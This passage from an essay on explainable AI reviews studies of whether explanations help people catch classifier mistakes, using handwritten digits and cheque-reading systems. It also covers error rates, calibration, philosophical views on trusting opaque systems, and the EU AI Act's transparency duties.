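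*Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example* (Kenny, Ford and colleagues, 2021) reports three studies with error rates from 3 to 60 percent. These appear to include the two experiments from 2020, so the papers shouldn't count as independent evidence. The third is probably an earlier experiment with 30 images, six of them mislabelled. Participants rated the correctness and reasonableness of single labels, and their trust in and satisfaction with the system as a whole. Explanations affected only how people saw the errors. People rated wrong labels slightly higher, which narrowed the gap between their ratings of right and wrong labels.

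The error rates were far higher than those of a good digit network. If a network were 99 percent accurate, a person who looked at 30 random digits would most likely see no mistakes and would have little reason to trust it less.

### Digits that participants cannot read

Participants in these experiments can read the digits themselves. If the label is 9 and the image is plainly a 4, they know to reject the label before they look at any explanation, so the explanation has little chance to help or mislead them. The results are therefore a poor guide to tasks such as reading a medical scan, where the person may not know the answer.

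Ford and Keane tested this by adding a script their participants didn't know. They recruited 96 native English speakers and showed each of them 21 MNIST digits and 21 digits in Kannada, a script from southern India. In each set, 12 labels were right and nine were wrong. Every label came with three similar training images. Before each set, participants saw an average image of each digit with its name, for comparison.

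| Measure | MNIST | Kannada |
|---|---|---|
| Average correctness rating of right labels | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| Average correctness rating of wrong labels | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Right labels that people recognised as right | Nearly 100% | 90% |
| Wrong labels that people recognised as wrong | 77% | 43% |

In these percentages, a rating of 4 or 5 counts as accepting the label and 1 or 2 as rejecting it. Ratings of 3 are apparently excluded. If so, participants who gave a wrong Kannada label a rating other than 3 accepted it more than half the time.

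Participants' reported trust did not differ significantly between the two scripts, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown that they had become much worse at catching the network's mistakes.

Asking people whether the explanations helped would not reliably show whether they did, either. Participants gave their highest helpfulness ratings, averaging 4.77 out of 5, to explanations of correct labels on MNIST, where they hardly needed help. Ford and Keane suggest that people may find an explanation helpful simply because they can easily see that the label is right. Explanations of wrong Kannada labels still averaged 3.71, although participants who saw them missed most of those mistakes.

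Ford and Keane conclude that the explanations did not help people find mistakes in the unfamiliar script. Their experiment can't establish this, because every participant saw explanations. People without them might have caught fewer mistakes, or more. But the experiment does show how much people's success on MNIST depends on being able to read the digits.

### Believing wrong answers

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, removed people's own knowledge in a different way. They used photographs of 200 bird species, which most people cannot tell apart, and left out the names of the species. They ran 19 studies with 50 participants each and tested four methods. GradCAM and BagNet produce heat maps, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree use prototypes. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right:

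| Method | Right predictions that people believed | Wrong predictions that people believed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 points |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 points |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 points |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 points |

Of these figures, the last column comes closest to measuring appropriate reliance. ProtoPNet has the largest difference, but even that would be of little use with an accurate classifier. Suppose a classifier gave 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and people believed them at ProtoPNet's rates. They would accept 659 right answers and 54 wrong ones, so the share of right answers would rise only from 90 to about 92 percent. They would also reject 241 right answers while catching 46 mistakes. With a digit network that is 99 percent accurate, a much larger share of the rejections would be needless.

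In a harder task, participants saw explanations for four possible species and had to pick the right one. When the network's answer was wrong, they succeeded 26.4 percent of the time with GradCAM and 32.0 percent with BagNet, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing.

Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations make people trust even incorrect predictions. The experiment supports a weaker claim because it had no group without explanations, and some people may tend to say that a computer is right even without an explanation. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also objects that HIVE did not show participants the strength of each match to a prototype, which the networks use to reach their answers. Kim and colleagues had simplified the explanations because participants in pilot studies found the full versions overwhelming. Complete explanations might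 help people tell right answers from wrong ones better, if people could follow them.

Participants still valued the explanations. Kim and colleagues asked them how accurate a classifier without explanations would have to be for them to choose it over one with explanations. On average, participants wanted it to be 6.2 percent more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 percent for high-risk ones, such as driving.

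Written explanations can have a similar effect. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a neuroradiology study in which people took detailed, fluent explanations from the language model GPT-4 as a sign of competence and followed its recommendations even when they were wrong.

### A readable model of flat prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes a better-controlled study, which gave everyone the same predictions and changed only how much of the model they could see. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of flats in New York with help from a linear model that used either two or eight facts about each flat. Some participants could see the model's weights, and others saw only its predictions. Rudin's objection to after-the-fact explanations doesn't apply to a linear model with two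 visible weights, because it is about as readable as a model can be.

People who saw the two weights understood the model better, in that they were better at predicting its output. But on ordinary flats they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw none of the eight-fact model's weights, although following them more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

When the model priced a made-up flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms much too high, people who could see its weights corrected the mistake less than people who could not. The model had added $350,000 for each bathroom without considering the number of bedrooms.

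In the first experiment, participants were slightly more confident in the readable two-fact model than in the hidden eight-fact one, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but they followed both equally closely. The difference in confidence did not appear when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices.

In the third experiment, the researchers measured reliance by how far people moved towards the model's prediction. If a person's first estimate is $u_1$, the model's prediction is $m$ and the person's final estimate is $u_2$, then

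$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}$$

Someone who first guesses $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. (A person can't settle halfway between a 4 and a 9, so a digit experiment would have to count how often people switch to the classifier's reading.) Again, weight of advice did not differ meaningfully between the readable two-fact model and the hidden eight-fact model.

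However, people who saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes better in this experiment than in the first two. They had priced every flat before seeing the model, which may have made them notice the unusual ones. In the fourth experiment, a note pointing out the unusual flats almost removed the disadvantage of seeing the weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore suspect that the extra detail had distracted people from the flats. For digits, a similar precaution would be to have a clerk read each one before seeing the classifier's answer.

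### Explanations with and without feedback

On average, explanations make little difference to how well people decide. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies of classification tasks. Adding explanations to a computer's advice raised people's accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.16. If participants' scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that would be a gain of 0.9 points.

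The true effect may be smaller. The measured effect was 0.05 in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.28 in those with the highest. Explanations by example, the kind used in the MNIST experiments, had an effect of 0.07, with an interval from −0.14 to 0.27. Haag measured accuracy, which is better evidence of appropriate reliance than a trust questionnaire, but explanations could help on some cases and mislead on others without this showing in the average.

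People may need to know which answers were right before they can learn when to believe an explanation. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 studies that compared people working with a computer against whichever of the two did better alone. When people got explanations but no feedback on the right answers, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. When they got both explanations and feedback, it did better by 0.30, though the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

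The negative figure means that people with explanations did worse than the better partner alone, not that they did worse than people given the same advice without explanations. It is therefore compatible with Haag's small benefit. The evidence for feedback is indirect. Only ten of the 74 studies had any condition with feedback, and none compared groups with and without it, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

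If feedback matters, MNIST is an unusually favourable test, because people who can read the digits can check the classifier's answer on almost every image themselves. People who can't read Kannada digits would need someone else to tell them the answers. Berger and colleagues point out that learning is harder when feedback is late or unreliable. A bank may hear about a misread cheque within days, when the customer complains, but a doctor may wait months to find out whether a classifier was right about a scan.

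## Is a measured error rate enough to trust a classifier no one can read?

Banks used digit networks long before anyone could explain them. From June 1996, several US banks used a cheque reader built around LeNet-5. LeCun and colleagues reported two years later that it was reading millions of cheques, though they give the rate as "per day" in some places and "per month" in another. The banks cared about how often the system was wrong and what would happen to the cheques it couldn't read with confidence.

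### Accepting and rejecting cheques

According to LeCun and colleagues, the banks considered an automatic reader worth buying if it read half of the cheques with less than 1 percent error and passed the other half to human operators. On 646 machine-printed business cheques, the LeNet-5 system read 82 percent correctly, rejected 17 percent and got 1 percent wrong. The previous system had read 68 percent correctly, rejected 31 percent and also got 1 percent wrong. The paper has no such figures for handwritten personal cheques, on which the amount is easier to find but much harder to read.

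At those rates, people would have to read 170,000 of every million cheques, and another 10,000 would have a wrong amount that nobody had flagged. The test also covered only 646 cheques, so a one percent error rate means about six errors. That is compatible with a true error rate from about 0.3 to 2 percent, so the test alone doesn't establish that the system met the banks' limit.

The system needed a measure of confidence to decide which cheques to reject. It first found the places where the amount might be and cut the ink into possible characters in several different ways. LeNet-5, which the engineers had trained to reject badly cut pieces, then scored each piece as one of 95 printable characters or as rubbish. A set of rules removed any sequence that couldn't be an amount of money. Each remaining reading $r$ had a total penalty $E_r$, and the system chose the reading with the lowest penalty.

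That penalty means little by itself, because some cheques are harder to read than others whatever the answer. The system therefore compared the best reading with its rivals on the same cheque. In simplified form,

$$\text{confidence}=\frac{e^{-E_{\text{best}}}}{\sum_r e^{-E_r}}$$

If the best reading has a penalty of 2 and its only rival has a penalty of 3, the confidence is 73 percent. If the rival's penalty is 7, the confidence is 99.3 percent, even though the best reading's penalty is still 2. A cheque whose confidence falls below a chosen threshold goes to a person.

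Raising the confidence threshold for accepting a classifier's answer reduces errors but leaves more digits for people to read. The Bell Laboratories group's second postal network from 1989 misread about 4.6 percent of handwritten digits when it had to classify every one. When it could reject about 9 percent of postal digits, its error rate fell to 1 percent. If both figures apply to the same digits, the network would have misread roughly four in ten of those it rejected. Its confidence therefore helped identify its mistakes, though people also had to read some digits it would have classified correctly.

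### What 100 mistakes in 10,000 establish

Suppose a network misreads 100 of 10,000 test digits. Its measured error rate $\hat p$ is 1 percent, and with $n$ test digits, a 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate is approximately

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}} = 0.010 \pm 0.002$$

or 0.8 to 1.2 percent. The calculation uses nothing about how the network works. It does assume that the test digits are a random sample of the digits the network will have to read, and that nobody chose the network because it did well on those same digits. The competitors in the NIST contest could have calculated equally narrow intervals from the census workers' digits, and the students' digits would still have proved them wrong.

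The error rate for single digits can also give a false impression of the whole task. With 99 percent accuracy per digit and independent errors, the chance of reading a five-digit postal code correctly is

$$0.99^5 = 0.951$$

so about one code in 20 has a mistake. Getting 99 percent of the codes right would require an error rate of about 0.2 percent per digit. In practice the errors probably aren't independent, since one person usually writes all five digits with the same pen. Mistakes then bunch together in the codes of people whose handwriting is hard for the network, and more of the other codes come out entirely right. The post office would lose fewer letters than the calculation suggests, but the same people would lose theirs again and again.

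### Confidence and calibration

A threshold is easier to choose if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about 90 percent of the answers to which it gives a probability of 90 percent are right, and likewise for every other probability. A calibrated classifier can still be inaccurate. A program that gave every digit a probability of 10 percent on every image would be perfectly calibrated on a test set with equal numbers of each digit, but it would be useless for telling the digits apart.

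Engineers can often improve calibration without retraining the network. In a common method called temperature scaling, they divide all the logits by one number, which they choose using labelled images kept out of training. If only two digits are plausible and their logits differ by 4, the leading digit gets a probability of 98 percent. Dividing the logits by 2 reduces this to 88 percent. The leading digit stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

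With calibrated probabilities, a bank can use its costs to set the threshold for accepting a reading. If it costs $0.10 to have a person read a cheque and $10 to correct a misread one, the bank should accept any reading with a probability above 99 percent (assuming people make no mistakes). If a mistake cost $10,000, the threshold would be 99.999 percent. A probability that high is much harder to check. To be 95 percent confident that no more than one answer in 100,000 is wrong, the bank would need about 300,000 test answers without a mistake, and MNIST has only 10,000 test images. A measured error rate is therefore harder to rely on when mistakes are expensive, even if the kind of image stays the same.

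Calibration may also fail when the images change, because it describes how often the network was right on one collection of images. If a bank bought a new scanner that moved each digit slightly off centre, the network might still give 1,000 of these digits a probability of 99 percent each but misread 200 of them instead of ten. The threshold wouldn't catch these errors, since all 1,000 digits would pass. Networks can be confident even about pure noise, so the bank couldn't rely on confidence to drop when the images change.

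The bank could guard against this by having clerks read a random sample of the accepted cheques as well as all the rejected ones. If the clerks checked 1,000 accepted readings and found 30 mistakes instead of the expected 10, the bank would know that something was wrong. It wouldn't know what, but it could stop relying on the old error rate.

### Reliability as a reason to believe

Some philosophers hold that evidence of this kind is enough. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) start from the problem that nobody can check every step of a large computation. If justifying a belief required such a check, hardly any computer simulation result would count as knowledge. They avoid this conclusion by adapting Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, according to which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to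 a reliable espresso machine, where one good cup makes it likely that the next will also be good, whereas a bad machine makes a good cup only by luck.

Durán and Formanek add that researchers must have grounds for calling the process reliable, and that the methods that supply those grounds need support too. They admit that they can't say where this chain of support ends. They name four sources: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They consider expert knowledge rather weak by itself, because experts can be idiosyncratic.

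All four have counterparts in digit recognition. Validation compares results with the world, as testing on labelled images does. Verification checks that a program correctly carries out the intended mathematics. It might have caught the rounding error in MNIST's processing, which a test set made with the same program could not reveal. Researchers can test robustness by checking whether networks of different designs classify an image the same way, although networks trained on similar data can make the same mistake. The cheque reader's years of use in banks provide the record of success.

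But Durán and Formanek wrote mainly about simulations, which usually start from equations that scientists already have reasons to believe. A digit network has no such theory of handwriting to start from. Verification can show that the training program works as intended, but it can't show that the trained weights are a good way to recognise a 7, so nearly all the support for the network has to come from tests. Durán has since extended the view to a broader range of algorithms, and *Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021) applies it to medical AI, arguing that reliability is a reason to trust a system's results even without transparency.

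Medicine already relies on treatments that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Some treatments with a clear rationale have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they expected that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it did not. Some authors therefore call it a "lethal prejudice" to prefer an interpretable medical system to a more accurate one. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, defend interpretability against this charge. In digit recognition, a bank that preferred interpretability and chose Frosst and Hinton's soft decision tree over the convolutional network they compared it with would get 245 more mistakes in every 10,000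 digits.

A problem for reliabilism is that a process can be reliable for one group of cases and unreliable for another, and every case belongs to many groups. The ordinary network in the MNIST-C tests, for example, read standard digits far better than shifted ones. A 7 that sits slightly to the left is both a handwritten digit and a shifted digit, so whether the network's reading of it counts as reliable depends on which group we use. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and a bank faces a practical version of it whenever a cheque looks a little unusual.

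Understanding how a network reaches its answers is useful partly because it suggests where the measured error rate will stop applying. Someone who understood this network's fully connected layers could have predicted its trouble with shifted digits before seeing any results. People can also find such weaknesses by testing, without understanding the network, but they will test only the changes they think of.

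### The same standard for people and machines

Nobody asks a bank clerk to explain how they recognised a 7, and most clerks couldn't. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue that people often hold machines to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. For instance, a lender may refuse a loan largely because of a first impression of the applicant's clothes and grooming, without realising it, and sincerely give other reasons afterwards.

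Zerilli and colleagues still think that people should have a right to an explanation of automated decisions. They want it to resemble the explanations people give each other, which mention the few considerations that mattered most and leave out the workings of the brain. For a misread cheque, the explanation might be "the system read the smudge as a crossbar", which is less complete than a list of 60,000 weights but much more useful to the customer.

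In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill sets out the argument in order to reject it. The first premise is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that these systems should be more transparent. The conclusion, that this worry is a mistake, is stronger than some of what Zerilli and colleagues write, since they also say they are inclined to join those demanding greater transparency. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend the double standard and describe two kinds of situation in which algorithms should meet a higher standard than humans.

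For reading digits, Zerilli and colleagues have a strong case. A bank judges its clerks by their mistakes, and it can judge a network the same way. But there are reasons to test a network more thoroughly than a clerk. If one clerk misreads barred 7s, only that clerk's cheques are affected, and a colleague who looks at the same cheque will probably notice the mistake. If a bank installs the same network in every branch, every branch makes the same mistake, and a second copy of the network can't catch it because it gives the same answer. People also know from long experience how other people misread handwriting. They expect mistakes on smudged digits, but a network may also misread a clear digit that is a few pixels off centre.

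None of this requires the network to be explainable. But it makes "as accurate as a person" a weaker assurance than it sounds, because the network and a person may fail on different digits, and the network's failures may be harder to foresee.

### Different purposes, different kinds of transparency

Much of this disagreement is about what transparency is for. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel distinguishes three kinds. Functional transparency is knowing what algorithm a program carries out, structural transparency is knowing how its code does so, and run transparency is knowing how the program actually ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data. A person can have one kind without the others. For example, someone can trace a small neural network's response to an image neuron by neuron and still not know what algorithm the network carries out.

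Creel's examples show why the kind of transparency matters. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the memory of a telescope carried by a balloon and corrupt its measurements. Understanding the algorithm perfectly wouldn't reveal this, but a record of what happened in the hardware might. Google researchers repeatedly altered images of random noise to make a network more confident that they showed a dumbbell, and the resulting pictures also had arms in them. The researchers suspected that the network had never seen a dumbbell without someone holding it, and that more varied training photographs would help. Creel counts this as run transparency because it revealed something about the training data, though it left the network's procedure almost as obscure as before.

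For a bank that reads cheques, run transparency is the most useful kind. The bank should know whose handwriting is in the training set, which scanner produced the images and whether either has changed since the last test. MNIST's rounding error was a fault of this kind, and it was found without interpreting any weights. A scientist who wants to know how a network recognises a 7 with so few errors needs functional transparency, which information about scanners can't provide.

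Creel accepts some partial explanations that others would reject. For example, Creel counts LIME as giving a type of functional transparency, even though the network never computes LIME's simple model. Rudin would object that the simple model and the network can disagree. Creel would presumably reply that a doctor can use LIME's short list of symptoms to notice a strange correlation, which is a legitimate purpose, and that an engineer who wants to repair the network needs something else.

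### What an average can hide

An error rate is an average, so it can be low even when most of the mistakes fall on one small group of people. Suppose 500 of 10,000 test digits come from people who learned to write in another country. If the network misreads 55 of those and 45 of the other 9,500, its overall error rate is still 1 percent, but it is 11 percent for the first group and under 0.5 percent for everyone else. Testers can discover this without looking inside the network, provided that someone recorded where the writers learned to write and thought to compare the groups.

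Jenna Burrell's 2016 article on opacity was concerned with classifiers that affect people's lives more than a digit reader does, such as those lenders use for credit scoring. A measured error rate is less reassuring for these classifiers. Anyone can look at a cheque again and see that a digit read as a 7 was a 1. But if a lender wrongly refuses a loan, nobody finds out that the applicant would have repaid it, so the mistake is never counted in the error rate.

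The labels may be wrong in a systematic way too. Creel discusses programs that predict whether a defendant will offend again, which often rely on the number of earlier arrests. If the police are more likely to arrest people of one race for the same conduct, arrests are a skewed record of offending. A program that predicts future arrests accurately will then reproduce the skew, and will score well on a test that uses arrests as the correct answers. Even where the labels are right, a low error rate can't show whether the program used grounds that a court or lender is allowed to use. This hardly matters for digits, because no one has a right to have a digit recognised by one stroke rather than another.

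Fragile grounds can be just as hard to see. One neural network was more accurate than the alternatives at predicting which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. This was true in the hospital records because doctors usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. But a hospital that used the predictions to decide who could do without intensive care would have put asthma patients in great danger.

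Both sides can use this example. The researchers noticed the problem and preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct, which favours transparency. A defender of testing can answer that the network was right about who dies under current treatment, which is what it was trained to predict, and that nobody had tested it for deciding who should get treatment. On that view, regulators should treat a classifier like a drug and approve it only for the uses in which it has been tested. That rule seems right, but someone still has to notice that a new use is different. Here the researchers noticed because they could see how asthma affected the predictions.

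### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, combines testing and explanation. Article 13 requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The makers must also supply instructions that describe the system's accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, include information that helps explain its output. The article doesn't require anyone to be able to read the weights.

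These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed sensitive areas, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists creditworthiness, recruitment and law enforcement among the sensitive areas, and medical devices and lifts among the products. It does not mention reading the amounts on cheques, so a bank may have to meet the transparency duty for the system that assesses its borrowers but not for the one that reads their cheques.

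High-risk systems on the market before those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.
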